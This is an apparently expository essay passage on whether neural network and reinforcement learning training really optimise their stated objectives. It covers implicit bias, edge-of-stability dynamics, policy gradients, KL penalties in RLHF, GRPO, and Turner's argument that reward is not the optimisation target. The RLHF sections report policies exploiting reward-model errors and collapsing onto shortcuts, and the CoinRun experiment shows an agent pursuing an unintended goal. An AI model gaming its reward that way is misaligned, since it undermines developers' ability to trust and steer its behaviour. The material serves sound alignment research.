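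In the abstract of his talk *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, Arora argues from this and two other results that even understanding the mathematics of deep learning requires going beyond optimising a single cost function (by which he means the training loss). His reason is that important things happen along the path of gradient descent that the value of the loss does not fully capture. One of the other results is that paths of low loss connect the solutions that gradient descent finds in realistic networks.

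Arora's claim is about explanation, and he does not deny that gradient descent lowers the loss. Someone who uses "optimisation" to mean only that the loss goes down can therefore accept everything he says. His argument does count against inferring a trained model's behaviour from its loss alone.

### Whether the bias is a hidden objective

A defender of the optimisation description can reply that we have the wrong objective, and that perhaps training minimises the loss plus a second term that nobody specified. This works exactly in the example with two parameters. Among all the points with zero loss, (1, 2) has the smallest value of w₁² + w₂², namely 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore finds the same solution as minimising the loss with a vanishingly small penalty on w₁² + w₂². For a start at (3, 0), the penalty is on the squared distance from (3,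 0), and for Adam from (0, 0), it is on whichever parameter is larger.

Some neural networks allow such a translation too. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) studies wide two-layer networks in which the first layer stays random and training changes only the second. In these networks, gradient descent without an explicit penalty has the same effect as adding a penalty on how irregular the learned function is.

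For other models, no such term exists. Researchers had conjectured that in matrix completion with two factors, the hidden term was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues found that this was false when few entries were known. Their trained matrices had a higher nuclear norm than was needed to fit the known entries, but a lower effective rank, a measure of how many patterns contribute substantially. They also cite a proof that with three or more factors, the path the matrix takes during training can't exactly match gradient descent on the loss plus any penalty term.

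*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a two-by-two table to rule out every norm as the quantity that training keeps small (a norm measures a table's overall size). The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, x, is missing. A procedure that kept any norm small would keep x within some fixed range, and for the usual norms it would choose 0. But with a probability of at least one half over random starting points, lowering the loss towards zero drives x, and with it every norm, towards infinity.

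This result makes sense in terms of rank. At x = 0 the two singular values are both 1, so the table has two equally strong patterns. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so a single pattern nearly describes the table. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest thinking of the bias as a tendency to minimise rank. They found the same tendency in experiments on a class of nonlinear networks, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops the idea further. The defender could propose rank as a new candidate for the hidden objective, though no one has shown that it works for networks in general.

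Vardi and Shamir have a more damaging result. They consider a single neuron with the common ReLU rule, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the neuron has three parameters and three training examples, with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and correct answers 16, 18 and 0. For every positive γ, the loss is zero when the first two parameters are 5 and −1 and the third is at most 1. But training from zero leaves the third parameter at roughly −0.11 if γ is 2 and roughly −0.21 if γ is 5. Early in training, the third example pushes the third parameter down until the neuron's output for that example is 0, and γ affects how far down the parameter goes.

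The two cases have the same set of perfect solutions, yet training reaches a different one in each. A penalty that depends only on the parameters would have to be lowest in that set at both solutions, so it could not explain why training reaches one rather than the other. Vardi and Shamir prove that for this neuron, any penalty consistent with gradient descent must have the same value at all parameter settings except possibly zero, and so would have no effect.

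They leave two possibilities open. The bias can be described approximately, since the parameters that training finds are at most twice as large overall as the smallest that would do. A penalty could also depend on the data. But they point out that if it may depend on the data in any way, a trivial solution is to make it 0 for whatever parameters training returns and 1 for all others. The same trick made a twitching robot the maximiser of a utility function, and it is just as uninformative here.

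So the reply works in some simple cases, but it gives up part of the original claim, because training in those cases no longer minimises just the loss that the developers chose. Where a hidden term exists, it can depend on the starting point, the optimiser and how the model is built.

### Training at the edge of stability

Training does not always lower the loss steadily. If the learning rate is too large, gradient descent overshoots the minimum, as it did with the small spam filter at a rate of 0.5. The threshold depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. If the curvature is a and the learning rate is ε, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ε · a, so the distance shrinks only when a is below 2/ε. The spam filter's loss has a curvature of 5. At a rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.5 and the distance halves with each step. At a rate of 0.5, the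 factor is −1.5, so each step moves the parameter to the other side of the minimum and further away from it.

Under standard theory, training should stay below this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that neural network training generally doesn't. They ran gradient descent on the full training set and measured the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most strongly curved direction. In a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/0.01 = 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, and after about 215 more steps the loss rose sharply. By the theory for simple curves, training should have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at about 200 or just above, and the loss kept falling over the long run,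 although it went up and down from step to step.

The learning rate seems to limit sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut it partway through a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new limit. With infinitesimally small steps, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Developers could avoid the unstable regime by using tiny steps, but training would be far slower. In one comparison it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000, and for standard networks on CIFAR-10 the necessary learning rates were unreasonably small.

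One could still describe gradient descent here as optimising the loss subject to a limit on sharpness, roughly as Cohen and colleagues do. But this limit is an odd constraint, because it appears in no formula the developers wrote and changes whenever they adjust the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharp solutions work better or worse on new data.

Later work has helped explain the process. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves in the same way and uses it to explain why training ends with a sharpness just below the limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) averages out the oscillations to derive an equation, called a central flow, for the smoothed path of the parameters. The equation predicts the long-term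 course of training for a variety of networks with high numerical accuracy. Central flows also show that adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes, drift towards regions where they can take larger steps, although the developers never stated this as a goal.

These results mainly concern gradient descent on the full training set, which almost nobody uses for real networks. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly.

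Random batches cause a further deviation. Each batch gives a slightly wrong slope, so with a fixed learning rate the parameters never settle. Glukhov (2024), in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning*, reviews the result that they keep moving within a region near the minimum, and that the region's width grows with the noise and with the square root of the learning rate. For example, if a loss has a curvature of 1 and the random errors in its slope have a typical size of 1, the parameter is typically about 0.23 from the minimum at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.07 at 0.01. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training for this reason. Glukhov doubts that lowering it solves the problem in practice. Classical proofs show that it does for simple bowl-shaped losses if the rate falls on a suitable schedule, but the losses of large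 networks do not have this shape.

### Adversarial training and shifting objectives

All these cases had at least one fixed loss, but a generative adversarial network has two parts with opposing losses. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training changes the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes, and changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more.

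For example, in a game with two players, one controls x and tries to lower the product x · y, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. At (0, 0) neither can gain by moving. If they start from (1, 0) and each takes gradient steps on its own objective with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). They keep circling (0, 0), but the square of their distance from it grows by 1 per cent with each step, so after a hundred steps they are about 1.64 away. Each player has taken the correct gradient step every time, but together they have not lowered any loss.

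If the discriminator were trained to perfection after every change to the generator, the generator would again have a single fixed objective. In practice, developers alternate between training the two, and training each one changes the other's loss. "Adversarial training" also refers to training one network on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause the largest possible error. This kind has a single objective, the error under the worst attack.

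Outside the laboratory, a model can change its own objective. Maier and colleagues mention recommendation systems, which change what people click on and therefore the data for the next round of training. Each round may lower its own loss without bringing the system closer to a fixed target.

### The objective satisfaction assumption

Maier and colleagues think many people in machine learning assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They call this the objective satisfaction assumption. Under their definition, it holds if the trained model has the lowest population loss of any function, including functions the network could not represent.

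Their case against it compares four functions. Let f* be the best function of all, f_class the best one that the network can represent, f_data the one with the lowest loss on the training data, and f_out the one that training delivers. If L is the population loss, the shortfall of the trained model is

L(f_out) − L(f*) = [L(f_out) − L(f_data)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_class) − L(f*)]

The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because training stops before reaching the minimum or gets stuck elsewhere. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the data are only a sample. The third is the approximation error, which is due to the limits of the network. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative, so that one error above zero is enough to refute the assumption, and that in practice all three are above zero.

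This is not quite right, because the optimisation error can be negative. The spam filter with one parameter had its lowest training loss at θ = 0.3, and two steps of gradient descent took it to 0.225. Suppose the best value for all the emails people will ever receive is 0.25. The excess population loss grows with the square of the distance from 0.25, so at 0.225 it is only a quarter of what it is at 0.3. Stopping after two steps would therefore give a better filter than training to the minimum. Maier and colleagues list early stopping as a source of optimisation error, but developers use it because it can improve performance on new data. If training stopped at exactly 0.25, the optimisation and estimation errors would cancel out.

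The conclusion still holds after this correction. The total shortfall can't be negative, since f* is by definition the best possible function, and the shortfall is extremely unlikely to be exactly zero for a large network.

However, the assumption is so demanding that its failure shows little about whether training is optimisation. A procedure can miss the best possible function and still be an optimiser, just as a route planner still optimises for distance if its path is a few metres longer than the shortest one. The assumption also concerns how well a model scores, which is separate from what the model does. Maier and colleagues introduce it as the belief that a trained model will act in a way that optimises its objective, but a perfect spam filter that only multiplies and adds would satisfy their formal definition.

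Maier and colleagues use the assumption's failure as the first step in an argument about advanced AI. The second step is that developers can't fully express what they want in a formula. This leaves two gaps between what developers intend and what they get. According to Goodhart's law, a measure also tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it hard. Since nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation would start to do harm, Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

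One of the two gaps supports this argument better than the other. Errors from too little training or too small a network shrink as developers train longer and use larger networks, and Maier and colleagues themselves note that such errors leave the objective unchanged. Skewed data and a badly chosen loss are more worrying, because harder optimisation can exploit them. But the mathematical results that Maier and colleagues cite show that only some kinds of gap lead to disaster. Developers who can't tell which kind they have do have reason to be cautious, but their uncertainty isn't evidence that the gap is of the worst kind.

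### Training as function approximation

Textbooks often describe deep learning without mentioning goals. They treat a network as a flexible function, which training fits to example pairs of inputs and outputs much as a statistician fits a straight line to a set of points. The line doesn't contain the squared error that the statistician used to choose it. Like any loss formula, squared error has no effect without data, and it only determines how the line responds to the points, for instance how far a single outlier pulls it.

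The function approximation account describes the same procedure as the optimisation account, and the code is identical. Someone who thinks of training as optimisation may ask how low the loss has gone and whether the network shares the aim of lowering it. Thinking of training as function approximation will lead them to ask what was in the data and how the function behaves between and beyond the examples, which are the better questions for a spam filter. Neither description alone is enough to answer them, though. The models with parameters (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) approximate their one example equally well, and only the implicit bias explains why training returned one rather than the other.

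A blog essay, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, objects that function approximation misses what distinguishes deep learning. It concedes that the mathematics and the code look like statistical model fitting, but suggests that training is more like teaching a student a skill. Developers often train a network to fill in missing parts of its input and then use what it has learned for different tasks, so the function they fitted is not the one they wanted. The choice of loss also seems to matter less than one would expect. Researchers have joined the early layers of an image network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them, and the combination worked almost as well as the originals. The essay also cites the log of a large language model's training at Meta, where engineers changed the optimiser mid-run and considered replacing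 one of the network's basic mathematical operations.

The comparison with a student is only an analogy, and the essay doesn't claim to have a full theory. But the joined networks are evidence against identifying a network with its loss. If two quite different losses lead to layers that can replace each other, much of what those layers compute isn't specific to either loss. The data and the architecture probably account for a good deal of it.

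Calling a neural network a function approximator leaves open how it calculates its outputs. A function can be anything that turns inputs into outputs, including a program that compares possible moves and returns the best one. If the training examples are a strong chess player's moves, a function that looks ahead might fit them better than one that doesn't. Some people find the function-approximation view reassuring because a fitted curve doesn't sound like something that could have plans. That is fair for a straight line, but not for functions in general.

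## Whether reinforcement learning algorithms maximise reward

Reinforcement learning seems to fit the optimisation definition of narrow AI better than supervised learning does, because rewards can depend on states. Its official objective is the expected discounted reward,

J(θ) = E[R₀ + γ · R₁ + γ² · R₂ + …]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, Rₜ is the reward for step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. But J itself, like a loss, is a function of parameters. To maximise reward in this sense, an algorithm has to return the parameters with the highest J. That would not settle what the resulting policy pursues when it runs, a point that the alignment researcher Alex Turner has stressed.

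Researchers do not always want the highest J. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward adds only 0.5 to J, so the policy with the highest J takes the reward of 1. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example of this kind and points out that the discounted objective corresponds to few real tasks. Most implementations discount anyway, because it is hard to estimate how a single action affects rewards far in the future.

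### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for raising J directly, in 1992. For a single decision, J is the sum of π(a) · r(a) over all actions, where π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward. The slope of J is therefore

dJ/dθ = Σₐ r(a) · dπ(a)/dθ = Σₐ π(a) · r(a) · d ln π(a)/dθ

The second step uses the fact that the slope of ln π is the slope of π divided by π. It turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy itself picks, which makes it possible to estimate the slope by trial and error. REINFORCE lets the policy pick an action, observes the reward, and changes θ by

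ε · r(a) · d ln π(a)/dθ

where ε is the learning rate. In longer episodes, the discounted total of the rewards that follow an action takes the place of r(a). Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general version of the formula, the policy gradient theorem. Thanks to this theorem, the algorithm doesn't need to know how a change in the policy would alter the states that the agent visits.

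Suppose a policy has two actions with a score each, h₁ and h₂, and picks the first with probability

π₁ = exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂))

Both scores start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The first action has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The slope of ln π₁ with respect to h₁ is 1 − π₁ = 0.5. If the policy picks the first action, REINFORCE changes h₁ by the learning rate times 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it picks the second, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The average change is 0.25 times the learning rate. Since J equals π₁ here, its true slope with respect to h₁ is π₁ · (1 − π₁), which is also 0.25.

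Single updates are noisy, but subtracting a baseline from every reward can reduce the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, the first action changes h₁ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second changes it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every update equals the true slope. Subtracting a fixed number never changes REINFORCE's average update, which depends only on the differences between the rewards of different actions.

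### Rewards that the policy has not found

If we add a third action with a reward of 10 and a probability of 0.001, and divide the remaining probability equally between the other two, the third action is by far the best. But its reward has no effect until the policy samples it, so until then REINFORCE makes exactly the same updates as it would if the reward were −10. At these probabilities, there is a 37 per cent chance that the policy doesn't sample the third action in the first 1,000 attempts.

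Meanwhile the algorithm becomes less likely to try the third action. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, a single rewarded choice of the first action raises its probability from about 50 to 73 per cent and lowers the third action's from 0.001 to about 0.0009. The true slope of expected reward with respect to the third action's score is positive, about 0.0095, and REINFORCE's updates match it on average. But this average comes from an increase of 9.99 once in a thousand attempts and tiny decreases in about half of the others.

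Value iteration, an older method, does not have to wait for a lucky choice. It starts with a complete model of the environment and repeatedly recalculates the value of every state:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

This uses the Bellman equation for the best policy as an update rule. In the corridor with cells A, B and C and a goal on the right, all values start at 0. Each sweep corrects one more cell, working back from the goal, and the values stop changing after the third sweep. In the example with three actions, one sweep would compare all three rewards and find the reward of 10.

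Value iteration maximises J if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the model is correct and γ is below 1. The values then converge to those of an optimal policy from any starting point. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 44 sweeps to cut the error by a factor of 100. However, these conditions are strict, and even a finite problem can be too large to sweep in practice. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million states per second would take over three million years.

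Q-learning needs no model of its environment. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and corrects these estimates from experience. It also converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Actual training runs are finite, so this guarantee holds only in the limit.

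The guarantee for REINFORCE is weaker. With suitable learning rates and a sufficiently smooth policy, the slope of J shrinks to zero, which may happen at a local maximum or on a plateau. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, adds in a footnote that standard neural networks rarely meet the smoothness condition that existing proofs require. So there is usually no proof that REINFORCE finds the highest J for the networks people train.

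### Updates that follow no function's slope

Some common methods are not gradient descent or ascent on anything. One is temporal-difference learning, which estimates a value function during training. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, its basic version makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + ε · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The rule moves one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. It resembles gradient descent on the square of the expression in brackets, but it treats V(s′) as a fixed number even though training changes that estimate too. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook therefore calls such rules semi-gradient methods. Etienne Barnard showed in 1993 that the average update is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

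The corridor shows why. Suppose the policy always steps right, and let x and y be the current estimates for B and C. The average update pushes x by 0.9 · y − x and y by 1 − y. On any smooth surface, the rate at which the slope in the x direction changes with y equals the rate at which the slope in the y direction changes with x. Here, the push on x changes by 0.9 for each unit of y, while the push on y does not change with x, so these pushes cannot be the slopes of a smooth surface.

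The method still works in this case. The estimates y and x approach their correct values, 1 and 0.9. The distance between the estimates and the correct values shrinks with every sufficiently small step, so the updates lower a function without following its slope. Barnard's result therefore rules out describing temporal-difference learning as gradient descent on some hidden loss, but it does not show that the method has no target. This example would qualify as an optimising system under Flint's definition, which requires only a tendency to return to a target.

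Whether the estimates converge depends on the network and the data. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy studied value functions that are linear in their parameters. According to Nota and Thomas's summary of the known results, temporal-difference learning converges for these functions if each state appears in the training data as often as the policy visits it. The error in the values stays within a fixed multiple of the smallest error possible for such a function. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general, and their estimates can diverge.

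Value estimates can diverge even when the function is linear, depending on which steps the training data contain. Suppose a model with one parameter w estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of ε, a step from the first state to the second changes w by ε · (0.9 · 2w − w) = 0.8εw. If the training data contain only this step and ε is 0.1, each update increases w by 8 per cent, and 100 updates take it from 1 to about 2,200. If the episode ends after the second state and the data include that final step just as often, its updates outweigh those from the first step and w shrinks towards 0.

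### The missing discount factor

Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE have a similar problem. In the true slope of J, γ discounts the rewards that follow an action, and a second factor, γᵗ, scales the whole update for step t because later rewards count for less in J. If γ is 0.99, the second factor is about 0.007 at step 500, so an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the end of a long episode. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omit this factor. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms mentions the omission.

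Nota and Thomas proved that the plain version of the update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent continues with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode. If it continues, it makes a second choice, which brings a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability depends on its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and both curves have a slope of 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the common update to θ₁ changes with θ₂ at a rate of 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.056, while the update to θ₂ changes with θ₁ at a rate of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.063. If the update were a gradient, these rates would be equal. They differ because the update to θ₂ omits the factor of 0.9.

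In this example the failure is harmless. Both updates are always positive, so both probabilities rise towards 1, which is the best policy.

In a second example, one parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing action 1 gives a total of 99, while always choosing action 2 gives −99. Action 1 is also better for an agent that cares only about the first reward. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0, so the true slope of J has only one term, 2p · (1 − p), which raises p. The common update also adds the term for the second state, −4p · (1 − p), which should have a weight of 0. The sum is negative, so p falls towards 0 and the policy approaches the worst one possible, whether or not rewards are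 discounted.

Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 and above if the task is long enough. A network that uses the same parameters in many states could also create the necessary link between those states. But the theorem does not apply when the discount factor is 1 or an episode has only one step, and it does not cover several additions that popular algorithms make to the plain update. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas say the update "need not" be a gradient, which is more accurate than the flat denial in Nota's 2022 paper.

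That later paper partly defends common practice. It treats the update as an approximate slope of the undiscounted total reward and proves that the error is at most some constant times 1 − γ. In the example with two choices and γ = 0.99, the update to θ₁ is 1 per cent too small and the update to θ₂ is exactly right. If the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule and γ rises towards 1 at least as fast, the method has the same guarantee as ordinary gradient ascent. However, the constant may be enormous for long episodes, so a discount factor close to 1 does not by itself ensure a small error. Methods without the extra factor have worked well in many applications, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

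### Language models and the penalty for change

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning with an objective that is not expected reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the same language model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the objective is

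J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)), with both sums over all answers y

Here p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The formula treats a whole answer as one action, so the problem with the missing discount factor does not arise.

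We can find the best p without calculus. Define

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p_ref and leaves

J(p) = β · ln Z − β · Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/p*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence between p and p*, and J is highest when this is 0. The best policy is therefore p*, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

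Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272, so the best policy gives the good answer only 23 per cent of the time, even when training succeeds. This policy scores 0.16 on the objective, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged reference model and 1 − ln 10 = −1.30 for a model that always gives the good answer. With β = 0.1, the weight of the good answer is 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,203, and the best policy gives it over 99.9 per cent of the time.

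Even then, the reference model still matters. If it gave the good answer only once in a million times, the best policy with β = 0.1 would give it about 2 per cent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

One can still describe this as maximising reward by counting the penalty as part of the reward, which becomes r(y) − β · ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)). But this new reward depends on the model's current probabilities, unlike a fixed function over states such as Deep Blue's score for a chess position. The same answer to the same prompt receives a lower reward as the model becomes more likely to give it.

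### Whether this is Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) suggests describing this kind of training as Bayesian inference instead. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for p* has this form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the probability of the evidence. In the example with β = 1, shifting the rewards to −1 and 0 does not affect the best policy, and it makes exp(r) 0.368 for the bad answer and 1 for the good one. We can treat these numbers as the probability that each answer is acceptable. The probability that an acceptable answer is the good one is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.368), which is again 23 per cent.

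Korbak and colleagues argue that, without a penalty, if a single answer has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward gives that answer every time. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks where maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would help, because people want more from a language model than its single best sentence.

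They also report that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to collapse. Generative distributional control, which brings a model close to a target distribution without maximising any reward, gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for adjusting language models.

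The comparison supports Korbak and colleagues' explanation of why the penalty is useful, but it does not show that the algorithm maximises nothing. Both descriptions concern the same formula and have the same best policy, so no measurement of a fully trained model could favour one over the other. The Bayesian description is also partly stipulated, because a reward is not an observation about the world, and developers, rather than the data, determine its weight by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices. It also does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model.

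Real training also stops before it reaches p*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at the same divergence but did not improve the true reward. Developers can also limit the divergence by stopping training early. This has a similar effect to a penalty, but the paper expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result holds for it.

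### Verifiable rewards

Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by, for example, checking the answer to a mathematics problem. There is no learned reward model to exploit, which weakens one reason for the penalty. Papers from 2026 differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a standard component of both kinds of training, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in its analysis. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same objective but sets β to 0, which removes the penalty, following two papers from 2025. These papers do not show what companies do with their largest models.

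Other researchers keep the penalty but change the reference model. In one phase of training, *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far as the new reference, so the penalty no longer holds the policy near the original. If developers repeated this often enough, the penalty would lose most of its effect. With β = 1 and the reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first round of full training raises the probability of the good answer to 23 per cent. A second round, with the resulting model as the reference, raises it to 45 per cent, and by the fifth round it reaches 94 per cent.

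Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly has the same expected reward, however it divides its answers among different correct solutions, so something other than the objective determines which policy training produces, as implicit bias does in supervised learning. With the penalty, the best policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, a property that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses in its calculations. But a small penalty does little to preserve these proportions. If the reference model uses two correct methods equally often, dropping one of them increases the penalty by only β · ln 2, or about 0.0007 when β is 0.001. *ARMOR* accordingly warns that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts while incurring little penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes penalising only changes in the proportions among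 correct answers, which leaves the model free to become correct more often.

Even with β set to 0, a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization does not simply maximise average reward. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes. The division changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right 1 per cent of the time, so the harder prompt's slope gets about five times the weight. With very large groups, and leaving aside the algorithm's other details, the updates follow the slope of 2 · arcsin(√q) averaged over prompts, where q is the chance of a correct answer. Like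 the average reward, this is highest when every answer is correct, but the two can favour different policies if doing better on one prompt makes the network do worse on another.

Subtracting the average also means that a prompt contributes nothing to the update when every answer in its group is wrong, because all the differences are 0. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, this happens to about 98 per cent of groups of 16 answers.

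## Whether trained models pursue the reward they were trained on

Even the policy with the highest expected reward might aim at something other than reward when it runs, such as winning or finishing its user's task, or it might have no aim. So reward, though the obvious candidate, may not be the objective that the optimisation definition of narrow AI requires.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that trained agents generally will not pursue reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a human reward optimiser would rather have the brain's reward signal without eating pizza than eat pizza without the signal. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent could qualify without representing reward internally. In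 a 2023 note, he limited the essay to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner's first premise is that REINFORCE uses reward to change the policy's parameters, and the policy need not receive the reward as an input. Reward is therefore not the policy's goal by definition, and whether a policy pursues it depends on what kind of network the updates have produced.

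Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that rewards it. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the robot's action, such as those that recognise rubbish and steer the gripper towards it. The robot may later work out what the button does, and predict that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to do so again. But Turner argues that this prediction gives the robot no motive to press the button unless training has already strengthened a tendency to seek reward.

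He also concludes that reward is not a kind of utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. For example, designers may reward an agent for each step along a corridor only so that it learns to reach the end, without valuing the steps themselves. His account describes policy gradient methods well, but not every algorithm. Value iteration uses the reward function to compare possible futures, so there the function does rank outcomes, whatever the designers intended.

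The first premise refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it does not show how often training produces them in practice. A different argument appeals to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, which would collect as much reward as possible whatever its motives. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world. Value iteration would eventually send an agent across the world to take a drug if the reward were large enough, but real learners never try most actions. A language model, however, may infer from what it has read that an action would score well, without having tried it.

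### What selection for reward selects

Another argument for expecting trained models to seek reward is that training keeps policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

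The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In an experiment published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end of the level.

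In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to learn one rule rather than the other. Moving the coin in a few levels might make little difference. If it were elsewhere in 1 level out of 100, an agent that always ran to the right would lose at most 1 per cent of the available reward.

CoinRun is a problem for the optimisation definition of narrow AI. The agent plays a single game, and its designers gave it a fixed reward for reaching certain states, but it learned to pursue something else. The experiment is weaker evidence for Turner's forecast about advanced agents, because a small network that has seen only a video game has no concept of a reward signal or a grader and so was unlikely to pursue either.

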